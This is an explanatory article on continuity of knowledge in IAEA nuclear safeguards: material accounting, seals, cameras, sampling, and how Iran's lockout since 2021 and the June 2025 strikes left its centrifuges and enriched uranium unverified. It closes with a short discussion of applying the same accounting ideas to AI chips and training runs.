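# Continuity of knowledge: why a gap in monitoring outlasts the return of inspectors, in nuclear safeguards and in AI accounting

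## What continuity of knowledge means in nuclear inspection

Continuity of knowledge is nuclear inspectors' term for an unbroken, trustworthy record of an item or a stock of material from one verification to the next. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed plants ever since. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not locate 440.9 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of its lower-enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Four Western governments told the agency's board that it had been without continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for "a year and a half", according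 to Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). If Iran let the inspectors back in, they would see what is there now but would still have to work out what happened while they were shut out.

### What a state has to declare

Safeguards are the declarations, inspections, measurements and instruments the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their legal basis is mostly the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. A state that joins the treaty without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and to let the IAEA verify this under a separate agreement. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) calls the usual form a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It covers all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in the state's peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or under its control elsewhere.

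The state reports its opening stock of nuclear material and then any changes to it. It also describes each nuclear facility, including its layout, the material inside and how that material moves through it. Under a rule the IAEA's board revised in 1992, a state should tell the agency about a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Previously, it could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The ordinary procedures do not cover mining and ore processing, and they apply in full only once the material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. A further agreement, the additional protocol, which states can decline to sign, widens the declaration to mines and certain wastes, among other things, and gives inspectors more access.

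The agency uses these declarations to look for diversion, meaning the removal of declared material to a forbidden or undeclared use. For comprehensive agreements, the IAEA glossary's definition includes removal "for purposes unknown". So when the record has a gap, the agency has a diversion problem if material has left peaceful activities and nobody can show where it went, even if no weapons workshop is found.

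### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors need to know whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it declares is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it declares everything the state has. Suppose a state declares ten cylinders of uranium in a storage hall, and inspectors count ten cylinders there and measure the contents. They have checked correctness but not completeness. If there is an eleventh cylinder in a shed across the country, the declaration is still correct about the hall, and the inspectors could count the cylinders in the hall every week without learning about the one in the shed.

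For a long time, IAEA safeguards dealt mainly with material at declared facilities. That changed after the discovery of undeclared material at undeclared places in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. In 1993 the agency started a programme to improve its ability to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 its board approved the model text for the additional protocol. In a state with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA now aims to detect three things: diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country.

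For the first of these, inspectors have a list that they can check to the end. No such list exists for the third, and visits to declared plants can't produce one, so the IAEA turns to other evidence, such as traces of uranium in dust, satellite images and whether everything the state has said about its nuclear industry is consistent. Even then, the agency concedes that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for credible assurance. Its strongest finding is the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. The agency first drew this conclusion in 1999, and can draw it only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force.

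Continuity of knowledge mostly protects correctness, because it lets the agency keep relying on a count it made months ago. But a gap in monitoring damages completeness too, since an unmonitored state can make new material or equipment as well as move the old. When inspectors return, they have to check both, and they may have lost the instruments that would have shown something being added.

Continuity of knowledge also requires a baseline, the verified starting inventory against which inspectors measure later changes. In 2025 Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned its first inspection for 13 June, but the bombing began that day. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. Because the agency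 never had a baseline for that plant, it has no continuity of knowledge to restore there.

### A record for the time when nobody is there

Inspectors are absent from nuclear sites most of the time. In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), an average of fewer than sixteen per state. The number varies widely, since many states have almost nothing to inspect, while Iran had inspections nearly every day before June 2025. But even a frequently inspected plant is usually without inspectors at night and on weekends, and a storage hall full of sealed containers may go a long time between visits.

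When inspectors are absent, the agency relies on what it calls containment and surveillance. Containment is the physical barrier around an item, such as the wall of a storage hall or the steel of a cask, together with the seals that would show if someone had opened it. Surveillance is observation, mostly by cameras. The same Xinhua report gives nearly 1,400 cameras in service in 2025 and more than 24,000 seals verified, or about eight seals for every field verification. These measures are meant to save inspectors work as much as to provide security. If an inspector measured a container in March and can show in September that nobody has opened or swapped it, the March measurement still holds and doesn't need repeating.

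The IAEA glossary gives an example in its entry on ways of holding a heavy container still. Spent nuclear fuel, the radioactive material that comes out of a reactor, is often stored in very large casks. To be sure that nobody has cut into the underside, an inspector would have to have the cask lifted. If the agency instead fixes a seal between the cask and something immovable, the unbroken seal "provides continuity of knowledge of the static position" of the cask, and nobody needs to lift it. The inspector knows only that the cask has not moved, and infers from this that the bottom is unchanged.

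Continuity of knowledge means keeping track of the identity and integrity of nuclear material, according to a survey of IAEA equipment in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, written when the agency was moving from video to digital cameras. It has to be the same material, and nobody may have interfered with it. The survey adds that inspectors must examine the whole sealing system, meaning the enclosure and the wire as well as the seal. Someone could cut a hole in the back of a box and leave the seal on the front intact.

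The record must be trustworthy as well as unbroken. Even uninterrupted footage can be useless to the IAEA if someone has tampered with the camera. If a part critical to an instrument's security has been compromised, the agency cannot authenticate the data or use the instrument to draw its conclusions.

A broken seal means that inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier measurement, but it does not show that anyone removed material. Wires snap, and plant operators sometimes have ordinary reasons to open things. One electronic seal in the Nuclear Engineering International survey logged every opening of its own housing as tampering, although the housing had to be opened to change the batteries. The item may be unchanged, but finding out requires remeasurement, which means counting or measuring it again. Saying that inspectors have "lost continuity of knowledge" is strictly a statement about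 the monitor, though people sometimes take it as an accusation. It would be equally true if the host state, the one under inspection, had done nothing wrong.

Continuity of knowledge can also be lost gradually. At an earlier stage of the dispute with Iran, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told his board that the agency's confidence in its ability to maintain continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time" and had recently dropped significantly further, according to remarks reproduced by the Crisis Group, which researches conflicts. By late 2026 he was writing that the agency had lost it. Between those two statements, the record was impaired but not lost, which is probably the hardest condition for anyone deciding how much to rely on it.

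### Enriched uranium, centrifuges and the amounts that matter

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Slow neutrons can split U-235 but not U-238, and U-235 is the useful isotope for most reactors and for bombs. Enrichment raises its share. The IAEA classes enriched uranium as low enriched below 20% U-235 and high enriched at 20% or above. Iran's most sensitive stock was at 60%, compared with roughly 90% for weapons.

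The usual machine for enriching uranium is the gas centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules containing U-238 drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle a little richer in U-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect hundreds in a chain called a cascade. Centrifuges are small enough to move by truck, so a state that has secretly built a few hundred extra can install them at a site the agency doesn't know about. Inspectors therefore need to know the number and location of the centrifuges as well as the amount of nuclear material.

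The IAEA judges the seriousness of missing material against the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 25 kg of U-235 in high enriched uranium, 75 kg of U-235 in low enriched uranium, and 8 kg of plutonium. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the minimum needed for a chain reaction. Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

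The agency also cares how quickly it would notice. It starts from the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium, already metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds, mixtures or scrap of the same materials, not irradiated | 1–3 weeks |
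| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

These IAEA estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state has already built the factories, tested the process and prepared the non-nuclear parts of the bomb, and they leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The IAEA uses such figures to set timeliness goals, which specify how soon inspectors should be able to detect a diversion. The customary goal is one month for unirradiated material that a state could use directly in a weapon, and longer for material that would take more time to convert.

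A gap in monitoring that is short by diplomatic standards can therefore be very long compared with the time needed to convert the material for a weapon. Six months without access is within the range of times that conversion might take for low enriched uranium, and several times longer than it would take for high enriched uranium. Iran's gap had reached about seventeen months by November 2026.

### The AI terms, and the missing account

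Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would borrow from this system, with declarations of computing equipment instead of uranium. An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work of building and running a modern AI model. A data center is the building or group of buildings that houses the chips and supplies them with electricity and cooling. People usually state its capacity in megawatts. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers.

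A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. For the largest models, many thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Once training ends, the weights are in effect the model. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. The comparison with uranium is weakest here, because stealing uranium reduces the amount left, while copying a file leaves the original intact.

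No international body is publicly known to keep a verified account of chips, data centers, training runs or weights. Some governments license exports of advanced chips, and companies publish some figures about their own facilities, but these don't provide the independently checked inventory that monitoring would have to start from. Inspectors would need to check its correctness and completeness, as they do for nuclear material. If a state declared 100,000 chips at three sites, for example, a monitor could test correctness by counting them, but to test completeness it would have to find out whether there was a fourth site.

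An AI accounting agreement would most need to cover the United States and China, but nuclear safeguards offer little precedent for inspecting either country comprehensively. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not oblige them to accept safeguards. Each has volunteered a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect.

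## How inspectors keep the record, and what a gap does to it

Nuclear material has to be measured before inspectors can vouch for it. The IAEA divides each plant into material balance areas, drawn so that the operator can measure whatever crosses their boundaries and, when necessary, everything inside. The operator lists every batch on hand with its weight and composition, and inspectors check the list against the material. If they can't measure some of it right away, they can seal it in place and measure it later. The checked inventory is the baseline for that area.

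After that the operator keeps books, adding whatever the area receives or produces and subtracting whatever it ships, uses up or discards. At the end of the period the operator measures the stock again. The difference between the books and the stock actually found is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. Its books show 1,010 kg. If the operator then finds 1,007 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. A negative figure would mean that the plant holds more than its books show. The closing stock becomes the next period's opening stock, so an unchecked closing figure also makes that period's balance less reliable.

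### Measurement error

Whether 3 kg matters depends on the kind of plant. In a store that holds only separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and anything else points to a mistake in the books or missing material. At a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, the books almost never balance exactly, because some material sticks in pipes and filters and every measurement is slightly off.

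Some of the error is random, scattering above and below the true value, and averaging repeated measurements removes much of it. Systematic error, like that of a scale that always reads a little heavy, stays the same each time, so repetition doesn't reduce it. Statisticians combine the errors in all four terms of the balance into one standard deviation, σ. If nothing is missing and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the calculated MUF will lie within 2σ of zero about 95% of the time and within 3σ about 99.7% of the time. A figure outside the chosen limits needs an explanation. The agency wants to avoid false alarms, in which it concludes that a state has lost material when it hasn't, but limits wide enough to keep them rare also let small real losses go undetected.

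The IAEA glossary gives the uncertainty to expect when closing a balance at each type of plant. The percentages date from the 1970s and are based on operating experience. The last column applies them to a balance of 1,000 kg.

| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty (1σ) | On a balance of 1,000 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 2 kg |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 3 kg |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 5 kg |
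| Reprocessing, uranium | 0.8% | 8 kg |
| Reprocessing, plutonium | 1% | 10 kg |
| Scrap storage | 4% | 40 kg |
| Waste storage | 25% | 250 kg |

These percentages become a serious problem in big plants. A reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium in a year. One percent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A state could remove enough for a bomb, record everything else honestly, and leave a MUF that looks like ordinary error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. A state can also take material without changing the books, and inspectors then have to measure the right containers to discover that the books are false. Or it can inflate its figures for waste and discards to get the balance it wants.

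Closing the balance more often reduces the uncertainty in each one. A monthly balance at the same plant would cover about 667 kg, with an uncertainty of just under 7 kg, less than one significant quantity. But material inside the process equipment is hard to measure while the plant is running, and a systematic error repeats every month with the same sign. So in a large plant the agency can't rely on accounting alone. It also needs to know that material moved only through the points where somebody measured it.

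### Seals, cameras and unattended instruments

A passive seal has no power supply or electronics. The IAEA heavily uses a metal one on a wire loop, which inspectors remove and examine. Another passive seal, the Cobra, closes on a loop of optical fibre and cuts some of the strands at random. The inspector photographs the pattern of cut ends and compares it at the next visit. An active seal runs on a battery. One model sends laser pulses round a fibre loop and records the date, time and duration of every opening.

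A passive seal can stay in place for years without service, but it can only show that someone opened it at some point since the last visit. An active seal can record the time of opening to the minute, as long as its battery lasts. If a state turns inspectors away for some months but leaves the seals alone, either kind may still cover those months, so a missed visit doesn't always leave a gap in the record.

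Cameras record doors, cranes and storage halls, and review software picks out changes of scene so that inspectors don't have to watch all the footage. Other instruments take measurements without an inspector present. At reactors that refuel while running, detectors near the core count the fuel bundles as they come out. Gate monitors detect radiation passing through an opening. At some research reactors, an instrument calculates the reactor's true power from the temperature and flow of its coolant, which can reveal whether the operator has been irradiating extra material. Finch, Chernikova and colleagues, in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal*, describe a portable neutron detector that collects data for more than eight weeks on its own battery. After that someone has to replace it, so it would run out during a lockout of a few months.

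Where the state agrees, instruments can send their data straight to the agency. They may also send what the IAEA calls state-of-health data, which show whether the instrument itself is working, so that the agency can send a technician before the record is interrupted. The instruments also keep a copy on site. *Applying Knowledge Retention to Preserve a Core Safeguards Technical Area* (Peter-Stein, Smartt and Corbin, 2019) describes a system of wireless seals for spent fuel stores from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. The seals report constantly to a collecting unit, which either forwards the data to the agency in Vienna or stores them for an inspector to pick up. If a state cuts the connection and touches nothing else, the agency stops receiving current data but may recover the record later. If the state also removes the recorder or refuses to hand over its data,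 that part of the record may be lost.

For material that is hard to measure again, the agency normally uses two containment and surveillance measures together, such as a seal and a camera. The measures need to be independent, because two cameras on the same power supply will both stop recording in a power cut, and anyone who knows how to fool one can probably fool the other.

### Making sure the data are genuine

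An instrument in a foreign plant is nearly always in the custody of the people it is there to check. The agency therefore has to authenticate the data, which means establishing that they came from that instrument and that nobody altered them. Encryption is a separate measure that keeps outsiders from reading the data.

In the mid-1980s, according to Peter-Stein and colleagues, Sandia built a video system with a housing that showed tampering and a check on the camera cable, but its analogue recordings limited this protection. A digital seal system from the same period included data authentication, and Sandia's research on it led to the cryptographic methods used today. In outline, the instrument uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each record. If someone without the key changes a record, it will no longer match its code.

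Before the IAEA puts a device into routine use, its own staff or outside experts look for ways to defeat it. Even then, authentication shows only that a recording is genuine and unaltered. A recording of a closed door can't reveal a tunnel under the floor, so inspectors also compare the building with the design the state declared.

### The recount, and how many items to measure

The balance period is usually a year, according to a 2017 book from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington policy institute. At the end of the period, the operator takes inventory and inspectors verify the result. Inspectors also make interim visits to notice a sudden diversion sooner. FDD adds that in practice the agency gives more weight to whether it could have detected the loss of a significant quantity over the whole period than to whether it would have detected the loss in time.

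Inspectors seldom need to measure everything. They group similar items and draw a random sample from each group. The usual formula for the size of the sample is:

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of items to measure, N is the number in the group, and β is how much risk the inspectors will accept of missing a loss. The symbol d is the smallest number of emptied items that would add up to the amount they are worried about. They calculate it by dividing that amount by the average content of an item and rounding up.

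If inspectors measure n items out of N, any one emptied item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample. The chance that all d emptied items are left out is about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose a hall holds 100 sealed cylinders of low enriched uranium, each containing 15 kg of U-235. Five of them hold 75 kg, one significant quantity, so d is 5. Counting would reveal a missing cylinder, but inspectors have to take measurements to find out whether five or more of the cylinders still there have been emptied. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1, and 0.1^(1/5) is about 0.63, so they need 100 × (1 − 0.63), or about 37 measurements. The approximation is good here, since an exact calculation gives a 90.7% chance with 37 measurements and 89.9% with 36. A 90% chance would take 90 measurements if only one cylinder had been emptied,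 and about 21 if ten had.

With intact seals the inspectors could skip most of the 37 measurements, and at a site with thousands of items the saving is large.

The formula assumes that a measurement always exposes an emptied cylinder, which is reasonable if all the uranium is gone. But a state could get the same 75 kg by taking 0.75 kg of U-235 from each of the 100 cylinders. Every cylinder in the sample would then be short by only 5%, which a quick radiation check might miss. Inspectors therefore use fast methods on most of the sample to look for large losses, and slower, more accurate methods on a few items to look for small ones.

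Sampling tests only correctness, however good the instruments are. The 90% applies to the 100 cylinders the state has declared, not to any it has hidden.

### What a gap does to the balance

Suppose a state shuts inspectors out of a working enrichment plant for six months and then lets them back in. They know the opening stock because they verified it before the gap. They can measure the closing stock if the state shows them all of it. But they have to rely on the operator's account of what was added and removed in between.

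Suppose the opening stock was 500 kg and the plant could produce up to 50 kg a month. The inspectors find 650 kg. The operator declares that the plant ran at half speed and that nothing left the plant. The table compares this account with another that fits the inspectors' findings equally well.

| | Operator's account | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 kg | 500 kg |
| Produced during the gap | 150 kg | 300 kg |
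| Removed during the gap | 0 kg | 150 kg |
| Closing stock | 650 kg | 650 kg |

With the operator's figures the MUF is zero. It would also be zero if the operator were lying, because both the extra production and the removal are absent from the books. More accurate scales would make no difference. The most that could have left unseen is:

opening stock + (greatest production rate × length of the gap) − closing stock

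In this case that is 500 + 300 − 650, or 150 kg. Each further month without monitoring adds as much as 50 kg to what the plant could have made, even if the stock it shows inspectors doesn't grow.

The same expression shows why some gaps are much easier to repair. A storage hall produces nothing, so the middle term is zero. If inspectors find everything that was there before, no quantity is left in doubt, though the measuring may take weeks. A year's gap at a storehouse can do less lasting harm than a month's gap at a large plant that was running.

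A gap creates more uncertainty if the monitor has also lost track of the production equipment, because the maximum production rate is then uncertain too. Suppose the plant starts at 50 kg a month and the state secretly adds 5 kg a month of capacity every month. It could make 390 kg in six months and 960 kg in twelve, compared with 300 kg and 600 kg at the steady rate. Doubling the length of the gap then more than doubles the uncertainty. This is why it mattered that the agency lost track of Iran's centrifuges as well as its uranium.

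Once inspectors return, they can treat the 650 kg as a new baseline and keep an unbroken record from that day. The next balance may close perfectly, but neither it nor any later balance for this plant will include the 150 kg. Other kinds of evidence may reduce the 150 kg figure.

### How confidence falls

The arithmetic gives the largest amount that could be missing. It doesn't tell the agency how far to trust the record at a given moment. Bean, Blair and Pickett (2014), in *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions with Confidence*, tried to set out what that trust depends on. The three worked at Purdue University and at the Sandia and Oak Ridge national laboratories, and their paper appeared in the bulletin of ESARDA, the European safeguards research association. They list:

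- how good the initial knowledge was
- how much time has passed since the measurement
- what surveillance there has been of the item's characteristics
- whether the information is authentic
- what the monitor knows about how its systems fail
- how many sources of data there are, and of what kind

Signs of attempted tampering, the skill of the opponent and advances in technology also count.

In their account, confidence is highest just after a measurement and falls over time, as questions accumulate about whether somebody has moved the item or a detector has stopped. The next check raises confidence again, while an equipment failure lowers it suddenly. Below some level, the record no longer supports a conclusion and the inspectors have to verify everything again. Their account doesn't specify that level.

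For a single method, such as one seal, they also offer a formula that multiplies the confidence contributed by each factor. Five factors at 95% each give about 77%, and if any factor is zero, the result is zero. To combine several methods, they take a weighted average, which is meant to avoid an all-or-nothing result. Under the IAEA practice they describe, when the agency uses two measures together, it accepts the result only if both worked, both support the operator's declaration and neither shows tampering. If a camera and a seal are used together and the camera fails, continuity is lost no matter how good the seal is.

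A surviving seal should get some credit, but the average gives it too little. Suppose a seal and a camera have equal weight and each gives 90% confidence. If the camera fails, the average drops to 45%, even though the seal is as good as it was and an inspector who had never installed a camera would still be at 90%. The paper calls the formula a significant simplification, since methods can share causes of failure, and it calls for a rigorous analysis of what each technology contributes. It is best read as a list of questions to ask, since it doesn't supply numbers that anyone could apply to a real gap.

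The paper is more concrete on how often to check. It borrows a rule from sound recording: to capture a signal without losing information, one must sample it at no less than twice its highest frequency. If a state would need twelve months to divert 75 kg of U-235 in fresh reactor fuel and enrich it further at a secret plant, inspectors should look at least every six months. This is only an analogy, since a diversion happens once and isn't a repeating wave, but the six-month interval does leave some months to react. The same reasoning applies to the equipment's own checks. An inspector might look at an electronic seal once a month, while the seal tests itself for tampering every millisecond and its link to the data collector every few seconds.

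Bean and colleagues also point out that the normal operation of a processing plant can erode continuity. When operators pour the contents of one measured container into three others, a little stays behind in the first container, the pipes and the filters, so the total becomes less certain even though nobody has done anything wrong. At such a plant the agency has to follow the process itself, through tank levels, flow rates or cylinder weights, as well as the material.

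### A breakdown and a lockout

The agency loses its pictures both when a camera fails over a weekend and when a state expels inspectors, but the consequences are very different.

When a camera fails, the seals usually stay closed and other detectors keep recording. State-of-health data may show when the fault began, and if a containment or surveillance measure has been compromised, the agency will normally hear of it by the fastest means available. Inspectors can arrive within days and compare the length of the outage with the time needed to cut open a container and move the contents. If any doubt remains, they can measure the contents.

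A lockout removes most of those remedies at once. Spare cameras don't help, because one decision by the host state stops every visit and can stop every instrument. The state chooses when the gap begins and how long it lasts, so the agency can't assume it fell at a harmless moment. The state also knows that nobody will come unannounced, and it has time to prepare what inspectors will find when they return. None of this shows that the state used the opportunity, but inspectors can't presume, as they reasonably can after a random fault, that nobody was likely to be ready to exploit the gap.

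In practice, accidental and deliberate gaps can be hard to tell apart. Bean and colleagues list nuisance tampering by an adversary among the possible causes of lost continuity, along with power cuts and failed communications. A series of short faults at a sensitive door should worry the agency more than one long fault somewhere less sensitive.

A gap in monitoring can also involve a single object. *The Problem with Continuity of Knowledge in Enrichment Plant Process Monitoring* argues that any instrument that flags abnormal material inside an operating enrichment plant needs some means of holding or watching that material until inspectors arrive. Otherwise the operator may feed the suspect cylinder into the process in the normal course of work, leaving inspectors with nothing to test and no way to confirm or dismiss the alarm.

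### Fuel that nobody can measure again

In all these cases inspectors can still measure whatever is left, but they can't do that with spent fuel in a closed underground repository. Finch and colleagues write that once the operator has put a fuel assembly in place and closed the repository, verifying it again is not feasible. From the last measurement onwards, inspectors have to rely entirely on seals, cameras, detectors and documents, and nobody will ever be able to check those records against the fuel itself.

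Monitoring is most vulnerable to a gap before burial. The agency can last see the assemblies when the operator loads them into disposal canisters at an encapsulation plant. After that, even a canister above ground is almost impossible to verify again. The canister then travels to the repository, where it may wait in a buffer store. Finch and colleagues suggest two independent seals on each transport cask, possibly with cameras, neutron detectors and location tracking along the way. But casks may leave every day, so the operator will almost certainly have to attach and remove the seals itself, which is not current agency practice. Haddal, Finch and Smartt study the same chain for waste containing plutonium, from a final measurement at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina to emplacement underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico.

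Even telling one canister from another is difficult. Engraving a number on the outside could start corrosion in a container that has to last for a very long time. Weight, temperature and radiation won't identify canisters well, because operators will probably load most of them similarly. Developers are working on marks inside the lid that an ultrasonic probe can read, and on a tungsten insert with a pattern of holes that shows up in the canister's own gamma rays, though the gamma signal fades over time.

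During operation the agency also has to watch every shaft and tunnel in case fuel comes back up. Shielded casks and piles of excavated rock can hide a canister's radiation, so Finch and colleagues recommend several independent measures at each entrance. After closure, the surface of the ground is the only sharply defined barrier left. The host state bans digging in a zone around the repository, and the agency monitors that zone, for instance with instruments that detect the vibrations of tunnelling.

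The damage from a gap therefore depends heavily on when it occurs. After the repository closes, reaching the fuel would require a large excavation, so if monitoring lapsed for a few weeks, inspectors could look for signs of digging afterwards. An unexplained hour while a canister was travelling from the encapsulation plant to the shaft would be far harder to resolve, because once the canister was underground, no measurement could establish what was in it.

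## How the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges and uranium, 2021 to 2026

Between February 2021 and June 2022, the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and of some of the raw materials of its nuclear programme. In June 2025 it also lost track of the enriched uranium. The agency describes each as a loss of continuity of knowledge, but the two losses have different causes, and the agency does not expect to repair both.

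### Centrifuges, heavy water and ore, 2021 to 2022

In the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its programme and much closer monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. Inspectors could watch Iran make centrifuges as well as use them. They put seals and cameras on the equipment that produced rotors, the tubes that spin inside a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of a rotor. They also tracked Iran's heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium and can give a country a way to produce plutonium, and its uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills extract from ore.

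The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments a year later and abandoned the last of them on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). That day it also stopped applying the additional protocol and the rule that a state must declare a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared nuclear facilities, but the ordinary agreement gave them little right to enter rotor workshops, which hold no uranium, or the heavy water plant, which the agency does not class as a nuclear facility.

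At first, an interim understanding limited the break in monitoring. The agency's instruments stayed in place and kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and inspectors could not view them. If Iran later returned to the deal and handed over all the recordings, the agency might still close the gap by reviewing them. In September 2022 the IAEA (2022) reported that the data recorded between 21 February 2021 and 8 June 2022 were still under its seal in Iran.

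Those recordings had a gap. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a private research group in Washington, pointed out that the agency knew nothing about what happened between June 2021 and January 2022 at a workshop in Karaj that made advanced centrifuges. Grossi reached a deal on 12 September 2021 to get his inspectors back in. By November he was complaining that Iran had not kept to it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

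On 8 June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras, The Jewish Press (2022) reported. The agency also lost the use of its on-line enrichment monitor that month. From then on, it had no instruments monitoring the production of centrifuges, heavy water or ore concentrate, so there would be no recordings for it to recover later.

Three months later the agency said that recovery would first require establishing whether the data under seal were complete and accurate. Even if they were, and Iran supplied all its records and accepted extra checks, the agency expected "considerable challenges" in matching Iran's declared inventory to what had existed before. The institute estimated that inspectors would have had about a year and a half of footage to review, followed by more than twelve weeks with no footage.

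That November the IAEA (2022) reported that any future baseline "would take a considerable time to establish and would have a degree of uncertainty". Grossi told his board the same month that the uncertainty would grow the longer the situation lasted (IAEA, 2022). At this point the agency still thought it could establish a baseline, though a poor one, if Iran went back to the deal.

Iran did not resume the monitoring, and by September 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and that "it will not be possible to restore" it. By then the workshops had been able to operate unrecorded for more than three years. Even if inspectors counted every rotor Iran showed them, they would not know how many Iran had made.

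Until 2025, inspectors still went to Iran's enrichment plants and could count the centrifuges there. Just before the bombing, the three established plants held a total of 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges. The agency knew about the centrifuges Iran had installed, but not about any it had made and put elsewhere. It had also lost track of Iran's uranium ore concentrate. A secret enrichment plant would need both centrifuges and uranium, and Iran would also have needed somewhere to convert the concentrate into gas without inspectors noticing. None of this is evidence that Iran built such a plant, but from 2021 the agency was less and less able to rule one out.

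### The stock on the day the bombing began

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. Inspectors had been in several of the plants days before the attacks began. The dates below come from the IAEA.

| What inspectors were checking | Last access |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge manufacture, heavy water production, ore concentrate | February 2021 |
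| On-line enrichment monitor | June 2022 |
| Uranium conversion plant, Isfahan | 21 May 2025 |
| Main enrichment plant, Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
| Underground enrichment plant, Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
| Pilot enrichment plant, Natanz | 11 June 2025 |
| New enrichment plant, Isfahan | never |

The agency estimates that Iran held 9,874.9 kg of uranium on 13 June, but nobody measured that total. The last regular report gave the stock as 9,247.6 kg on 17 May. To update that figure, the agency combined what Iran had told it, what inspectors had verified up to 12 June, and estimates of what the plants had probably produced, based on their past operation.

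Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, the most sensitive material, and the agency estimated the rest. The estimated 8 kg contains at most 4.8 kg of U-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The agency has not published a similar breakdown for the rest of the stock.

Nearly all the uranium was uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the compound that centrifuges process as a gas. In the table below, the amounts and the changes since 17 May are the agency's figures. The last two columns are calculated from the top of each enrichment band, so they are upper limits. They count the uranium enriched up to 20% as high enriched.

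| Uranium on 13 June 2025 | Amount (kg) | Change since 17 May (kg) | U-235, at most (kg) | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF6 enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 | +169.7 | 47.8 | 0.6 |
| UF6 enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 | +515.6 | 301.2 | 4.0 |
| UF6 enriched up to 20% | 184.1 | −90.4 | 36.8 | 1.5 |
| UF6 enriched up to 60% | 440.9 | +32.3 | 264.5 | 10.6 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 | 0 | – | – |
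| Total | 9,874.9 | +627.3 | – | – |

The Business Times figure of 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium is the sum of the first three rows. It leaves out the 834.4 kg in other forms, including fuel.

Press reports that Iran had the material for ten bombs, if it enriched the uranium further, are based on the figure of about 10.6 significant quantities. In the four weeks before the attack, the stock at 60% was growing by about 1.2 kg a day, or close to one significant quantity a month. The amount in the 20% row probably fell because Iran was feeding that uranium back into its cascades to make more at 60%.

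A stock like this is easy to move, since one truck could carry it. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that high enriched uranium is usually kept in cylinders about a metre long and 12 cm across, and that the 440 kg could fit in 16 of them or somewhat more.

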